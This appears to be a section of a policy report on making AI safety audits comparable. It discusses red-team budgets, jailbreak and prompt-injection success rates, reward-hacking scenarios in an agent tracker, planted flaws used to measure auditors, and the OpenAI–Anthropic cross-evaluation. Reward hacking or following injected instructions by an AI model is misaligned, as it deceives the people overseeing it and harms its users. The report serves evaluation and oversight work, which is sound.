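Planting many flaws in one copy of a model can change how auditors search, so the organisers could spread the 80 flaws over several copies, though the auditors would then have more copies to test. Someone other than the developer should choose the flaws, because a developer could make its auditors look thorough by planting obvious ones.

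#### Logs, plans and publication

The network advises keeping full records of what the model received, wrote and did, and a separate log of the judge's decisions. Each record should include the model version, the company serving it, the version of the test code and all settings. Evaluators should also label every run as debugging, tuning or final. Without those labels, an analyst might count trial runs as results, or a team might dismiss a disappointing final run as a trial.

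In attack tests, evaluators should make every planned attempt even after one succeeds. The extra attempts cost money, but they let an analyst calculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts. Analysts also need the results for individual questions to fit mixed models like those of NIST.

Preregistration means settling the research plan before collecting data. As the network describes it, evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before they connect to the model. The plan should list every test, the budget, the scoring rule, the treatment of cheating and the conditions for stopping early. Readers can then see which results are missing. Skilled attackers have to react to what the model does, so for attack tests the plan should fix the number of hours and the definition of success but leave the methods open.

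The contract should then let the evaluator publish all the results of the planned evaluation. As a workable compromise, the developer could have a fixed period to ask the evaluator to remove trade secrets or dangerous details, and the evaluator would mark each removal in the text.

### What current guidance and rules cover

The network's guidance makes a similar distinction between fixed and tuned tests. Evaluators should always score outputs with the same criteria and graders, but they should hold prompts and settings constant only when the purpose of the test requires it, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

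This guidance covers existing automated tests, mostly of capability, which are only part of a typical audit. It excludes red teaming, propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results, so two of the three results in the invented audits, the attack success rate and the count of flaws, are outside its scope. The network refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents, although it considers many of these practices useful for them too. It also leaves open whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing power count as good practice, so two evaluators could both follow its advice with very different budgets.

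The network built on AI 800-2, a NIST draft of voluntary practices. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance on analysis and reporting is especially useful for comparisons, since the network's own guidance stops before interpretation. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 but doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December.

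NIST has since moved on to other kinds of evaluation. Its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term also used in CAISI's new name, CAISSI.

The network notes that Appendix 3 of the safety chapter of the EU's code for AI providers requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects what the evaluators think they measured and not a fault in the test. External validity means the result holds outside the test, and reproducibility means another team could obtain it again. These qualities make a result more trustworthy but do not make it comparable with another. Tests with 2.5 million and 50 million tokens could both have all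 three qualities and still give very different scores for the same model.

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a programme launched in July 2026, is the closest thing to a common core test. Developers can submit models, and researchers can contribute test data and tasks. NIST tests every model with the same data, measures and scoring, and developers never receive the test data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the first tests are for models that process images as well as text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. The programme will expand in four phases. NIST warns that early results, which come from few datasets, may not predict performance in other uses.

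This programme removes many differences between evaluators because one organisation runs all the tests. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. The programme's first subjects also don't include cyberattacks or biological misuse, the risks that worry governments most.

American rules do less to specify how thoroughly evaluators must test. The White House has announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models but is not releasing it publicly, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether two evaluations that follow it used similar budgets. The Illinois law and the federal bill mentioned earlier set how often developers face outside evaluation. Unless someone also sets the budgets, attempts and access, two annual audits can differ as much as the light and deep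 audits did.

### What three comparisons held constant

When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its revised set of tasks and software, it kept measuring the same quantity and re-ran earlier models, which let Costa check whether the change had affected all models equally. But METR changed the tasks and the software together, so we can't tell from the two versions' results how much each change contributed. Separating their effects requires running some models on the old tasks with the new software.

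#### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models and compared the results with those for its own models. Both reports cover the same six models: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company used the other's models through the developer API, and each relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the tests.

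*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An auditing agent based on Claude held long simulated conversations with each model, starting from the same 250 prompts. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations with the models' identities hidden, except in rare cases where a model named itself. This removes one source of bias, though a Claude judge might still favour answers in Claude's style.

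The most important difference between the two halves was the reasoning setting. Anthropic's auditing tests ran the Claude models without extended reasoning, while OpenAI switched reasoning on in most of its tests. OpenAI (2025) found that this setting affected the results, and not always as expected. Claude resisted one kind of jailbreak better with reasoning off. Readers therefore can't assume that the two reports tested "Claude Opus 4" under the same conditions.

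OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions shows that giving models identical prompts doesn't guarantee that they are tested equally thoroughly. People had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word to other models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3, as OpenAI had expected for that reason. The Claude models may have had other weaknesses that nobody looked for. A fairer test of resistance would give attackers the same number of hours with each model and let them find new prompts.

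On another jailbreak test, Claude performed as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for the automated grader's mistakes. The companies' tools also didn't fully work with each other's products. Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro because its tools didn't work well with the connection that model required, and it couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI left out one group of tests because the companies structure their instructions differently.

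Neither company claimed to have made a precise comparison. Bowman and colleagues say the absolute scores are not meaningful, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of starting prompts. They add that clear differences between models generally reflect real differences in behaviour. The exercise was therefore better at revealing kinds of bad behaviour than at ranking models. The companies also exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings, which any two evaluators could do with little effort.

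#### A public tracker of agents' behaviour

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) describes a tracker that tests how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The tracker found large differences between models, with open-weight models doing worst. Its tests include 25 scenarios for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task. They also measure whether a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, succeeds within 15 attacks.

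A common limit of 15 attacks is a strength, though the models' ranking could still change with a limit of 150. The number of scenarios also limits precision. If a model cheats in 5 of 25 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for its cheating rate in similar scenarios is about 7% to 41%.

A gap between open and closed models may also partly reflect the protections around them. If testers reach a closed model through its developer's service, filters may stop some attacks, while an open model that they run themselves has only the protections they add. Customers can use such a comparison to judge which product is safer as supplied, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

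### Tests that wear out

A fixed core test gives developers a target, a problem NIST discusses in another draft, AI 200-2. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the draft cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the draft offers organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital choosing an AI system needs a test that resembles its own work, but tailored tests can't replace a common one. If every buyer uses a different test, their results won't show which of two products is better for anyone else.

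Keeping test questions secret helps a benchmark stay useful for longer. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve beneficial or harmful purposes. Scale AI built it with CAISSI and has evaluated about 30 models on it. Max Fenkell, who runs the company's government relations, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need questions that models have never seen.

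Outsiders can't find bad questions in a hidden test. Chouldechova and colleagues needed to read supposedly harmful requests to discover that many were harmless. A hidden test also becomes less secret with use, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers. NIST therefore relies partly on rules, and promises that no model will train on its evaluation data, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

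Replacing part of the test each year would deal with many of these problems. If the organisers replace a quarter of the tasks every year, consecutive rounds share three-quarters of their tasks. The organisers can publish the retired tasks so that outsiders can check them for mistakes. Testing the same anchor models in every round shows how much harder or easier the new test is. Replacing tasks also helps when the best models begin to solve nearly all of them and the test no longer separates those models.

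#### Putting the year on the rating

Car safety ratings are a precedent for changing a test openly. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars in Europe and rates them out of five stars, regularly makes its requirements stricter. It puts the test year on each rating, warns buyers against comparing ratings from different years, and marks old ratings as expired.

The Fiat Punto's crash ratings show why the year of a test matters. Euro NCAP gave the car five stars for protecting adult occupants in 2005 and no stars overall in 2017. The car on sale in 2017 was still the same basic design, so most of the drop came from changes to the tests. Euro NCAP had also replaced separate ratings for adults, children and pedestrians with one overall rating, so the stars no longer measured the same thing. A buyer who saw only "five stars" on an old Punto and "four stars" on a new car could easily have chosen the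 less safe one.

AI evaluators could label their scores in the same way, for example as "core test 2026, 2.5 million tokens, 10 attempts". The network already recommends version numbers whose first digit changes when an evaluation's design changes significantly. Readers could then compare scores directly within a version and use anchor models to compare across versions. AI ratings would have to expire sooner than car ratings because a developer can update a model many times a year.

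### Shared setups, minimum standards and disclosure

Whatever shared harness evaluators choose, some models will do badly in it, as GPT-6 Astra did when it couldn't keep its hidden reasoning. In the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise, the shared tools excluded o3-pro entirely. The strongest-effort test can reveal abilities that such a model's core score misses. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because testers who know one company's models well will get better results from those models.

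Developers can also come to treat a minimum standard as a maximum. If a rule requires at least 2.5 million tokens per task, a developer has little reason to pay for more, particularly when a higher score on a dangerous capability would bring extra obligations. A regulator could instead require testers to raise the budget until the score levels off, and treat the model as possibly above the danger threshold if they stop earlier. This would give the developer a reason to pay for further testing. The required budget would also rise as models learned to use more tokens, so the rule would not become outdated as a fixed minimum would.

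Publishing more about tests could help attackers, but the risk depends on what evaluators publish. Working jailbreaks are dangerous to release. Readers need the number of attempts, the hours spent, the judge's error rates and the share of planted flaws found to make most of the corrections, and these figures are much less useful to an attacker. However, the hours to a first success show which model is easiest to break, so evaluators may need to delay publishing that figure until the developer has a fix.

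Evaluators can also keep a registered plan secret at first by publishing only its hash, a short code calculated from the text that would change if anyone altered a word. When they later release the plan or show it to a regulator, anyone with the text can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. Confidential logs are a harder problem, because outsiders who can't read them have to trust the evaluators' decisions about what counts as a flaw. A second evaluator with access should therefore recheck a sample.

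### Rewarding developers for finding more

A developer that pays for a thorough audit risks a worse public record than one that pays for a light audit, because a thorough audit can find more flaws. Any rule based on the number of flaws found makes this problem worse, because the cheapest way to do well under it is to search badly.

It would be better to reward developers for showing that their tests find flaws than for the hours or money they spend. Rewarding hours or money would encourage more testing, but a developer could buy a lot of effort that finds little. A regulator could use planted flaws to measure how good each search was, then rate each model by the highest total number of flaws consistent with the evidence. In the invented example below, two developers have models with 20 real flaws each, and an independent organiser plants 20 more in a copy of each model.

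| Invented example | Light search | Deep search |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws found | 5 | 15 |
| Planted flaws found | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| 95% interval for the detection rate | 9% to 49% | 51% to 91% |
| Highest plausible total of real flaws | 58 | 29 |
| The same after fixing every flaw found | 53 | 14 |

The developer that searched deeply found three times as many flaws as the other, but its highest plausible total is half as large. If both developers fix everything they find, its advantage grows. These figures allow for chance in the detection rate but not in the number of real flaws found, so a full calculation would give wider ranges. The developer that searched lightly can improve its rating by paying for a better search, even though that search will find more flaws.

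This rule works only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones. A developer might also train its auditors on the kinds of flaw that organisers usually plant, so the organisers would have to keep changing the kinds they use. A regulator should check the fixes with new prompts before giving credit for them.

For incidents, a regulator could require companies to search a fixed number of randomly chosen runs and publish that number beside the incident count. Assuming the search recognises every incident, a company that finds none in 1,000 runs could still plausibly have a rate of up to 3 per 1,000. A company that finds 5 in 100,000 runs could plausibly have a rate of up to about 12 per 100,000, or 0.12 per 1,000. If the regulator rated companies by their highest plausible rate, the second company would do better despite reporting more incidents.
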